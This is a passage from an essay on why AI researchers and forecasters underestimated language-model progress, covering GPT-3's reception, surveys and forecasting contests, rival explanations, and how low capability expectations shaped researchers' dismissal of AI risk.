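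Their results also suggest why the earlier gains had looked so small. Without examples, nothing in the prompt shows that the missing word must end the sentence, so a model gives some probability to words that would merely continue it. With examples, even a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters beat the older model with 17 billion, though the smallest version scored almost 20 points worse than it did without them. Bisk and colleagues had reasoned from real evidence, but the test partly measured whether a model could identify the task.

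Two essays by Gwern describe a cold reception for GPT-3 in May 2020. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, researchers showed remarkably little interest, and what discussion there was tended to be dismissive. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* recalls people scoffing at the waste of training a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains, and sums up the consensus with the title of a critical post, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Some of the silence may have had nothing to do with views on scaling, since OpenAI had published the paper without a blog post or a publicity campaign, few people could try the model at first, and Gwern thinks the pandemic distracted everyone.

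The blogger nost, who had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing, later explained that this didn't mean the model was disappointing. In a July 2021 draft, *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021) objected to testing a model through prompts, because a model trained to continue text isn't trained to show what it can do, and it may fail because the prompt didn't make the task clear. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples did about as well as a fine-tuned version of BERT, an earlier Google model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than the tests could show, nost argued, or most of its size was wasted. Gwern cites nost's original post as a dismissal of GPT-3, but nost thought the paper might have understated the model's abilities.

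That blogger did have doubts about scaling, and stated them precisely. The argument that larger language models would lead to human-level AI had four steps:

1. The loss will keep falling as developers add computing power and data.
2. It could fall all the way to the limit set by the unpredictability of text.
3. A model at that limit would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Models gain ability fast enough along the way for this to matter soon.

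nost accepted the first three and rejected the fourth, predicting that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal" and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The prediction about reasoning was badly wrong, though later progress also depended on new training techniques. By the time the draft appeared in November 2021, nost no longer endorsed all of it. The draft is still useful as a real case of someone who trusted the scaling laws and expected too little.

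Gwern had been sceptical too. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern recalls that in 2004 the case for scaling had "smacked of numerology", and that the argument for learning intelligence from text felt like a magic trick. Gwern later got the impression that the gains were tailing off, partly from the same 17-billion-parameter model that Bisk and colleagues discussed. Even after GPT-3, Gwern's answer to what a larger model would learn was "I don't know". Both bloggers could publish their views without a conference accepting them, so academic credit is unlikely to explain their doubts.

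"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" won one of the NeurIPS best-paper awards in December 2020, about half a year after it appeared. The award counts against the idea that the field refused credit for scaling, but Brown and colleagues presented few-shot learning as their main result, and the committee may have rewarded a new phenomenon rather than a larger model. Earlier that year ACL, the main conference on language technology, had also given a prize to a skeptical paper, in which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

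### What language researchers believed in 2022

Prizes reflect the views of a few judges. Two years after GPT-3, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language technology, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They also asked respondents to guess their colleagues' answers.

The survey ran from May to June 2022. Michael and colleagues advertised it on mailing lists and social media and at a conference in Dublin. They also wrote to 568 senior researchers and gave $10 to charity for each response. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 had co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. The published results cover only these 327, about 5 percent of the 6,323 researchers who met that condition. Of the 327, 58 percent were from the United States, compared with 35 percent of ACL's members,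 and 73 percent worked in academia.

Respondents marked each statement as agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. They then guessed, in bands of 20 percentage points, what share of the target group would agree or weakly agree. The averages below use the midpoint of each band.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
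| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on related sciences, such as linguistics | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

The 30-point gap on the first statement was the largest in the survey. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that part of it may come from people guessing near the middle when they were unsure. The other gaps in the table also run towards 50 percent, so such guessing could explain much of them.

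A tendency to guess near the middle can't explain the answers about linguistics. Half of the respondents thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51 percent said the same of strong assumptions designed by experts. On average, respondents guessed 12 to 19 points too low when estimating these shares, which put their guesses further from the middle than the true figures. So researchers probably overestimated how many of their colleagues had accepted Sutton's bitter lesson. Michael and colleagues suggest that discussion of recent large models had given a misleading impression of the field. A doctoral student who privately doubted scaling might have felt almost outnumbered even though most colleagues shared those doubts.

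By 2022 researchers thought scaling was more popular than it was, and most wanted less of it, which is nearly the reverse of the old complaint. The 17 percent had agreed with an extreme statement, that scaling could solve practically every important problem without new techniques, so the other 83 percent may still have expected a lot from the next models.

Fifty-seven percent of respondents agreed that large models were a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the survey deliberately left undefined, and 58 percent agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field. Among those who considered this a priority, 74 percent saw recent work as progress towards AGI, compared with 37 percent of the rest.

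Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed objected to the comparison and would have accepted a milder one, so the share with serious concerns was probably higher. Twenty-three percent found such a catastrophe plausible but still expected NLP to have a good effect on the world.

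The survey also allows a rough test of whether the need for academic credit made people doubt scaling. If it did, respondents in industry should have been noticeably more confident in scaling. The results don't break down responses to the scaling statement by sector, but the correlation must have been weak, because it isn't among the ten strongest between background and opinion, and the weakest of those was 0.19 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison is imperfect because 62 percent of the industry respondents also had jobs that depended on publishing. Still, people who relied less on universities for recognition do not seem to have held very different views on scaling.

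### Bowman on underclaiming

Researchers' survey answers may differ from what they wrote in papers. Samuel Bowman of New York University, who helped run the survey, argued in a 2022 paper that NLP researchers often understated what their best systems could do. One of his main examples was a well-known 2017 experiment in which adding a distracting sentence to a passage caused question-answering programs to fail. Researchers kept citing it as a weakness of language technology in general, even though newer systems handled the test much better. Bowman thought such claims damaged the field's credibility, made it harder to deal with the harm systems were already doing, and left people less prepared for more powerful ones.

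The disputes over GPT-3 support part of this. If a prompt can hide an ability, as nost argued and the LAMBADA results suggest, one failed prompt is weak evidence that a model cannot do something. In August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's mistakes in MIT Technology Review and concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. The mistakes were real, but they could not show how well GPT-3 would have done with clearer instructions.

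A serious objection is that test scores can also exaggerate a model's ability. Brown and colleagues warned that a fine-tuned model may match humans on a benchmark by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. Tests designed to make systems fail can reveal this, and researchers would learn less if they avoided such tests for fear of seeming too negative. An old result may also remain relevant if newer systems share the same weakness, but Bowman complained that people often hadn't checked whether they did.

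Critics can also reply that exaggeration does more damage, because companies can profit from it and reach a far larger audience than academic papers do. That may be true, but understating what a system can do doesn't correct exaggerated claims about it. A harder objection to answer is that Bowman's case rests on examples, which show that underclaiming happened but not how common it was compared with overclaiming.

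Bowman argued that researchers understated what large models could do largely because of a well-meaning reaction against hype. Researchers with that motive would have done so even if their field had given full credit for work on scaling.

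## How far forecasts fell short, and why

Dated forecasts record what people expected before they knew the answer, so they are better evidence than later memories of being surprised. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of contest problems for strong high-school students, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The other two tested whether systems could recognise what happens in short videos and what is shown in pictures subtly altered to fool them.

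The forecasters expected scores of 12.7 percent on MATH and 57.1 percent on MMLU by June 30, 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the scores reached 50.3 percent and about 68 percent, far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on video, but slower on altered pictures.

The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google announced Minerva, the system that set the record, on the day the question closed. Had the announcement come a day later, the record at closing would have been about 7 percent, and the forecast would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters had predicted a little over 50 percent for 2025, so Minerva's score came about three years earlier than they expected, regardless of when the question closed.

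### What the contest says about scaling

MATH's creators had given a reason to expect slow progress. Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter of the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, quotes their finding that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size". They concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale.

They were largely right about what it would take. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google built Minerva. Google started with a general language model of 540 billion parameters, which scored about 9 percent on MATH. Further training on mathematical text raised the score to about 34 percent. Having the model attempt each problem many times and taking its most common answer raised it to 50 percent. With the same methods, a version with only 8 billion parameters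 scored 25 percent, about twice what the forecasters had expected from the best system in the world.

A forecaster who had foreseen only the size of Google's model would have predicted about 9 percent, which is lower than the contest forecast. Disbelief in scaling therefore can't explain most of this error, which is probably the best-known underprediction in the field.

Similarly, Chinchilla set the MMLU record, scoring over 7 points more than DeepMind's earlier Gopher with the same computing power. Dividing that power better between model size and data therefore accounted for well over half of the 11-point forecast error.

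AI researchers might have done even worse than the forecasters. Steinhardt had publicly called the MATH forecasts surprisingly high, and he thinks he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. However, he had no dated predictions from other researchers to check his impression against. He published his own forecasts in July 2022, and the scores a year later fell well within his range. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he suggests that researchers predict better when they have to write down numbers than when they chat with colleagues.

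### Surveys of AI researchers

Many more researchers have answered surveys about the distant future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, the last with 2,778 respondents. One question was about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another was about when they could do the same for every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance.

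| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but the changes between surveys are informative. The 2022 survey took place two years after GPT-3 and the first scaling laws for language models, yet the forecast date for AI that could do every task was only one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

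The dates are much less reliable than they look. An AI that can do every task can presumably do every job, but respondents put the two milestones about 70 years apart. Their answers also depended on the form of the question. In 2023, people who named a year for a given probability put a 50 percent chance of AI doing every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. This difference is larger than the 13-year shift, but Grace and colleagues still found a significant shift among people who answered the same form of the question in both years.

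The surveys show researchers underestimating AI progress in some areas, but not all. Respondents in later surveys gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 individual tasks that appeared in every survey. According to Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 respondents expected too much of game-playing and robotics and too little of language. In mid-2022, researchers thought AI was still years away from writing a high-school history essay, but it could do so within months.

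### Experts against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with excellent records in general forecasting, mostly on subjects such as geopolitics. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease try to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to what later happened. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long passages of text.

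| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events given a 25 percent chance should happen about a quarter of the time, so no single figure for the experts is strong evidence that they forecast badly. If the four outcomes had been unrelated, the experts' figures would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But the same progress in language models drove all four, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

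The experts may have done better on AI partly because they knew about Minerva, which Steinhardt points out appeared shortly before the first forecasts were due. The superforecasters seem to have missed it, and initially gave only a 5 percent chance that the MATH score would pass 55 percent by 2024.

Experts may also expect more from their own field. Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were more so. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The same optimism would make experts' forecasts look good in a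 field that moves fast and bad in one that moves slowly. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups also greatly underestimated what companies would spend, predicting that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. Within months, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Even a firm believer in scaling could have made this mistake. A reader of Planned Obsolescence found in the tournament's report that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters.

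### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had several years of scaling to learn from, and their forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed predictions by 421 people the AI Digest newsletter had recruited, mainly on social media.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
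| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure. But even from the correct figure, tripling revenue in a year would have produced only about $19 billion.

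The respondents were not typical. Half of them expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030, and most of those who worked in AI had no more than five years' experience. In that year's forecasts, the respondents who expected AI to surpass people by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but they were no more accurate. The more sceptical group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

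Some people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best system scored 74.5 percent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75 percent. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly higher than the scenario had predicted.

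AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists other predictions that failed, including Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026 came true. The site collects the loudest public predictions, so it tends to pick exaggerated ones, but the failures show that some prominent people were wrong in the opposite direction, expecting too much from AI.

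### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts then fell behind again. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions by several groups, including his own. In 2025, as a member of an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the score had already reached 94 percent by September 2026.

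The panel's later surveys went out of date almost at once. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. But the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 beat the 2026 forecast by solving five problems instead of two.

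The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. Participants forecast the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

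The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd, who had put the chance of AI doing so by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, writes that it seems to have solved one of them in September 2026.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. In January 2026 Cotra predicted what AI could do by December in five areas, and in August scored the predictions. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecast. Cotra had given an 80 percent chance to AI solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and in July several systems got perfect scores. Game-playing and game design were somewhat ahead, and making short films and organising events were roughly on schedule.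 Cotra had given only a 20 percent chance to AI planning a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, and no system had come close.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies mostly expected slightly too much progress. Developments they predicted would take six months took between six and 18.

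Superforecasters are sometimes less cautious than experts, however. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), they expected AI to overtake them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Many of them thought the test favoured machines and that losing would prove little. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, so even the more optimistic group had underestimated AI progress.

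### Five explanations

Forecasts fell short, especially in language and mathematics, but this doesn't show that prestige was responsible. The rival explanations differ on who should have been wrong, and about what.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige norms | People who depend on academic credit underpredict most, and improve once scaling earns credit | Superforecasters did worse than experts, and large errors continued into 2026 |
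| Too little computing power in universities | Researchers at rich companies believe in scaling and act on it | Few rich laboratories pursued language models as large as GPT-3 before 2020 |
| Reasonable doubt about returns and data | Doubt follows disappointing results and fades when results improve | Early results often were disappointing, but forecasts barely moved between 2016 and 2022 |
| General caution | People underpredict fast change in any subject | They underpredicted AI revenue but overpredicted hydrogen and carbon capture |
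| Hindsight | Forecasts made in advance are too high about as often as too low | Errors went both ways, but in language and mathematics forecasts were mostly too low |

### Prestige

The superforecasters' predictions are hard to reconcile with the prestige account. Superforecasters don't need machine-learning conferences to accept their papers, yet they gave lower probabilities than the experts to all four AI outcomes in the tournament. Evidently, something other than academic credit can lead forecasters to underpredict, and by more than the experts did.

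This doesn't rule out prestige as a cause, because superforecasters rely on what experts write. If researchers understated what large models could do, as Bowman argued, superforecasters would have picked up the same doubts. The best test would compare experts who depend on academic credit with equally well-informed experts who don't. The 2022 survey of language researchers allows only a rough version of that comparison, and it found no strong link between working in industry and believing in scaling. Todd's ranking seems to fit the prestige account better, since company leaders depend least on academic credit and expected the most from AI. But they had also seen unreleased models and had products to sell, which could explain their expectations too.

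A second problem is that well-funded companies held back from scaling. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer and Baidu researchers measured how error falls with more data, but OpenAI, a smaller organisation, built GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern noted that Google Brain and DeepMind could easily have afforded such a model, and concluded that they did not share OpenAI's belief in scaling.

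I think this counts less against prestige than it first seems to.

Company researchers could easily have brought a prestige norm into industry, because they had trained in the same university departments as everyone else and published at the same conferences, and their employers used those publications to recruit. But their managers had less reason to care about that norm, and the delay was short, since DeepMind described the 280-billion-parameter Gopher in 2021.

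The prestige account explains the timing least well. By 2022, language researchers already overestimated how popular scaling was, and companies were competing to hire people who could train large models. If a norm against scaling had been the main cause of low forecasts, the forecasts should have improved steadily from then on. Instead, they were good for 2025 and far too low for 2026.

### Computing power

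Moravec complained about scarce computing power in 1976, and the shortage in universities later became a gap between institutions. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences and found that, after 2012, large technology firms and the 50 top-ranked universities increased their share of AI research and crowded out lower-ranked universities. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic-only teams had also become less common in research that needs a lot of computing power, especially on large general-purpose models.

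These studies explain well why few academics built large models, but they explain less about what academics believed, because anyone could read the published results. Being limited to small experiments probably affected beliefs indirectly, because researchers had to guess how larger models would behave and often had no way to check.

The companies that held back had the machines, so a lack of means can't explain why they didn't use them. Their case is stronger evidence against that explanation than against the one based on prestige.

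### Reasonable doubt

For much of the field's history, making a network larger failed to improve it. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on the pictures used to train them. They fixed this by adding connections that let information skip layers, and deeper networks then did better. Large language models likewise needed a suitable design, enough varied text and a stable training procedure, and a researcher who lacked any one of these would have had good evidence against scaling.

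Doubts about later progress also had some basis. In the first tests on the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and Kaplan and colleagues expected their own formulas to break down not far beyond the size of GPT-3.

If evidence alone had driven researchers' views, GPT-3 and the scaling laws should have shifted forecasts in the 2022 survey by more than a year. Researchers seem to have responded much more to ChatGPT, a product they could use, than to published curves. They may have had good reason to be unsure what the curves meant for useful abilities, but the delay suggests that many hadn't paid close attention. Prestige could have contributed to this inattention, as could the difficulty of keeping up with a large field.

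### Caution

Cautious forecasts usually do well. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. People who have learned from such questions will tend to do badly when something changes quickly.

The errors in revenue forecasts support this explanation. No prestige norm discourages anyone from predicting high sales for a company, yet forecasters underestimated AI revenue for 2025 by nearly half. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

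But forecasters weren't cautious about hydrogen, carbon capture, robotics or AI systems that altered pictures can't fool. They may instead expect moderate progress in everything, which is too little for technologies that take off and too much for those that stall. Todd describes doing something similar in early 2025. He couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration in AI would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a benchmark. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as going from 10 to 20, but the first gain looks trivial.

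This is probably the best single explanation of the recent errors. It accounts for mistakes about revenue as well as benchmarks, mistakes by outsiders as well as experts, and some of the overpredictions.

### Hindsight

Because scaling succeeded, people remember those who doubted it and forget the large bets that failed. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build powerful parallel computers for logical reasoning, which fell well short of its main aims. Even among large language models, Chinchilla beat a model more than seven times its size. Backing every proposal for a bigger machine or model would have wasted a lot of money.

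Hindsight therefore probably makes the doubters look more foolish than they were. It can't explain the results of the contests and surveys, because participants answered in advance. However, people may write more about the questions with surprising answers. Forecasts that overestimated progress in robotics and on SWE-bench Verified have received much less attention than those that underestimated progress on MATH.

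### Was it a mistake to value new methods?

New methods accounted for a substantial part of the progress in language models, so the field had some reason to respect them. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. They fitted a scaling law to more than 200 measurements of models from 2012 to 2023, allowing each unit of computing power to become more effective over time. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power. But growth in computing power contributed more to the improvement.

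*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, examines which methods produced these gains. Earlier estimates implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed important innovations from small models, one at a time, to measure how much efficiency each had added. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, assessed from published work, accounted for less than another tenfold gain, leaving most of the total unexplained.

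They then compared transformers at several sizes with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Allowing for this growth, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers. Hestness and colleagues had found that better designs lowered the error curve without making it steeper, but the transformer apparently did make it steeper.

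The value of a method and the value of scaling can depend on each other. A university group that compared the transformer with the LSTM on a small budget would have seen only part of the transformer's advantage. A company that had spent GPT-3's budget on an LSTM would have got much less for its money, so people who doubted scaling before the transformer was introduced in 2017 had a better case than people who doubted it afterwards.

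Available chips also influence which methods seem good. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can win because it suits existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. One example is neural networks, which lost out for decades until graphics chips became available. Hooker suggests some current ideas may be losing for the same reason. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, rely on operations that today's chips handle poorly. If researchers worked only on what already scales well, they might never find out whether such ideas were worth building hardware for.

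It was therefore reasonable to value new methods, since the field needed the transformer and could not have known in advance who would invent it. The norm was harder to justify when researchers got credit for small improvements they had tested at only one small size. Most of the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues examined added little, while one became far more valuable as models grew. To tell them apart, reviewers would have needed to see each method tested at several sizes, as Banko and Brill had shown with their grammar programs in 2001.

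## How doubts about capability became doubts about risk

Doubts about capability led to doubts about risk only if researchers used their low expectations of AI as a reason to dismiss the danger. Several prominent researchers did so publicly from 2009 onwards.

### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its 25 members included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

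Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was generally sceptical about a large-scale loss of control and doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. Horvitz and Selman gave no detailed reasons, but they contrasted AI with the biology of 1975, which had just acquired a powerful new technique. They wrote that AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

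One group on the panel suggested telling outsiders that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and drawing attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Panel members still wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and another group warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI in malicious software. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a much longer project that grew out of the panel.

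About five years later, Bart Selman, the other chair, recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. Selman said many AI researchers had since become more concerned, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. He took the success of deep learning as support for Moravec's view that hardware had been the bottleneck, and admitted that the field hadn't predicted it.

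### Bostrom's book and overpopulation on Mars

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI might improve itself until it far exceeded human intelligence, and that humanity could die out as a result. He worried that working out how to control such a system would take longer than building it.

Khatchadourian (2015) wrote in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, called it "ridiculous" to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had spoken of a "Frankenstein complex", but gave Khatchadourian a more careful answer. He accepted that the field would one day face profound questions, and said much of the disagreement was about time scale. He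 thought nobody responsible would expect anything remotely like AI within five to ten years.

Ng's reply became the best known. He told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought neither was productive yet. Asked about AI in 40 years' time, he said human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He pointed out that translation programs had processed far more matching English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people.

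Ng had sat on the AAAI panel in 2009. Fortune (2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference in 2016 and added that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

Meanwhile, work on AI safety was becoming more respectable. In January 2015 over 70 researchers, including DeepMind's three founders and Bostrom, signed an open letter, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. In the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) asked for research on how to gain AI's benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". Horvitz and Selman were among its listed authors, and nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine printed it. Elon Musk pledged $10 million for safety research, and academics applied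 for the money.

The letter's wording was so mild that someone could sign it while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely. The signatures are therefore good evidence that researchers had come to accept safety as a subject, but we can infer little from them about what those researchers believed about extinction.

### The argument from remoteness

Put together, the replies to Bostrom amount to an argument with four premises:

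1. AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe only if it were at least about as capable as people.
2. Current methods will not produce such a system, even with much more computing power and data.
3. The new ideas that it needs are many decades or centuries away.
4. Nobody can do useful work now on a danger so distant.

From these it follows that AI researchers should spend their time on something else.

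Premise 1 is reasonable for loss of control, but it leaves out deliberate misuse, which the AAAI panel had already worried about. Only Premise 2 depends on scaling. Ng's translation example supports Premise 2 less than it seems to, because a program that learns inefficiently can still become very capable with enough text and computing power.

Even if human-level AI needs more breakthroughs, it doesn't follow that it is far off. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, agreed that more breakthroughs were needed, but told Khatchadourian that these can happen overnight. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is only one case, and many promised breakthroughs never came. But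 researchers who gave numbers didn't usually expect human-level AI to take centuries. In a poll that Bostrom conducted, the median AI researcher put a 50 percent chance on it by 2050. Sutton gave a 25 percent chance of it by 2030 and a 10 percent chance that it would never come.

Judging premise 4 means comparing how long AI will take with how long safety will take. If making AI safe needs 20 years of research, then on Sutton's figures even a programme that began in 2015 would have had at least a 25 percent chance of finishing too late. Yoshua Bengio says he once believed a better defence of premise 4. If human-level AI will work quite differently from today's systems, nobody can design safety measures for it yet. This defence relies on premise 2, so it fails if larger versions of current systems turn out to be enough to reach human-level AI.

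The conclusion is also only about what to work on. Ng accepted that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. Other people easily lost the distinction between a problem not worth working on now and one that could never arise. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) told readers that AI would not someday control the human race, but then quoted Ng saying only that he saw "no clear path" to sentient AI.

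### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Geoffrey Hinton's case is unusually good evidence because he spoke about the danger both before and after he changed his forecast. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, with Khatchadourian listening, he told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". He already thought political systems would use it to terrorise people, and said that less intelligent things don't have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

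Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. His views had changed mainly on when AI would become smarter than humans. TechSpot's *Artificial intelligence pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google over risks of emerging tech* quotes him as saying that he used to think this was at least 30 to 50 years away, and no longer did.

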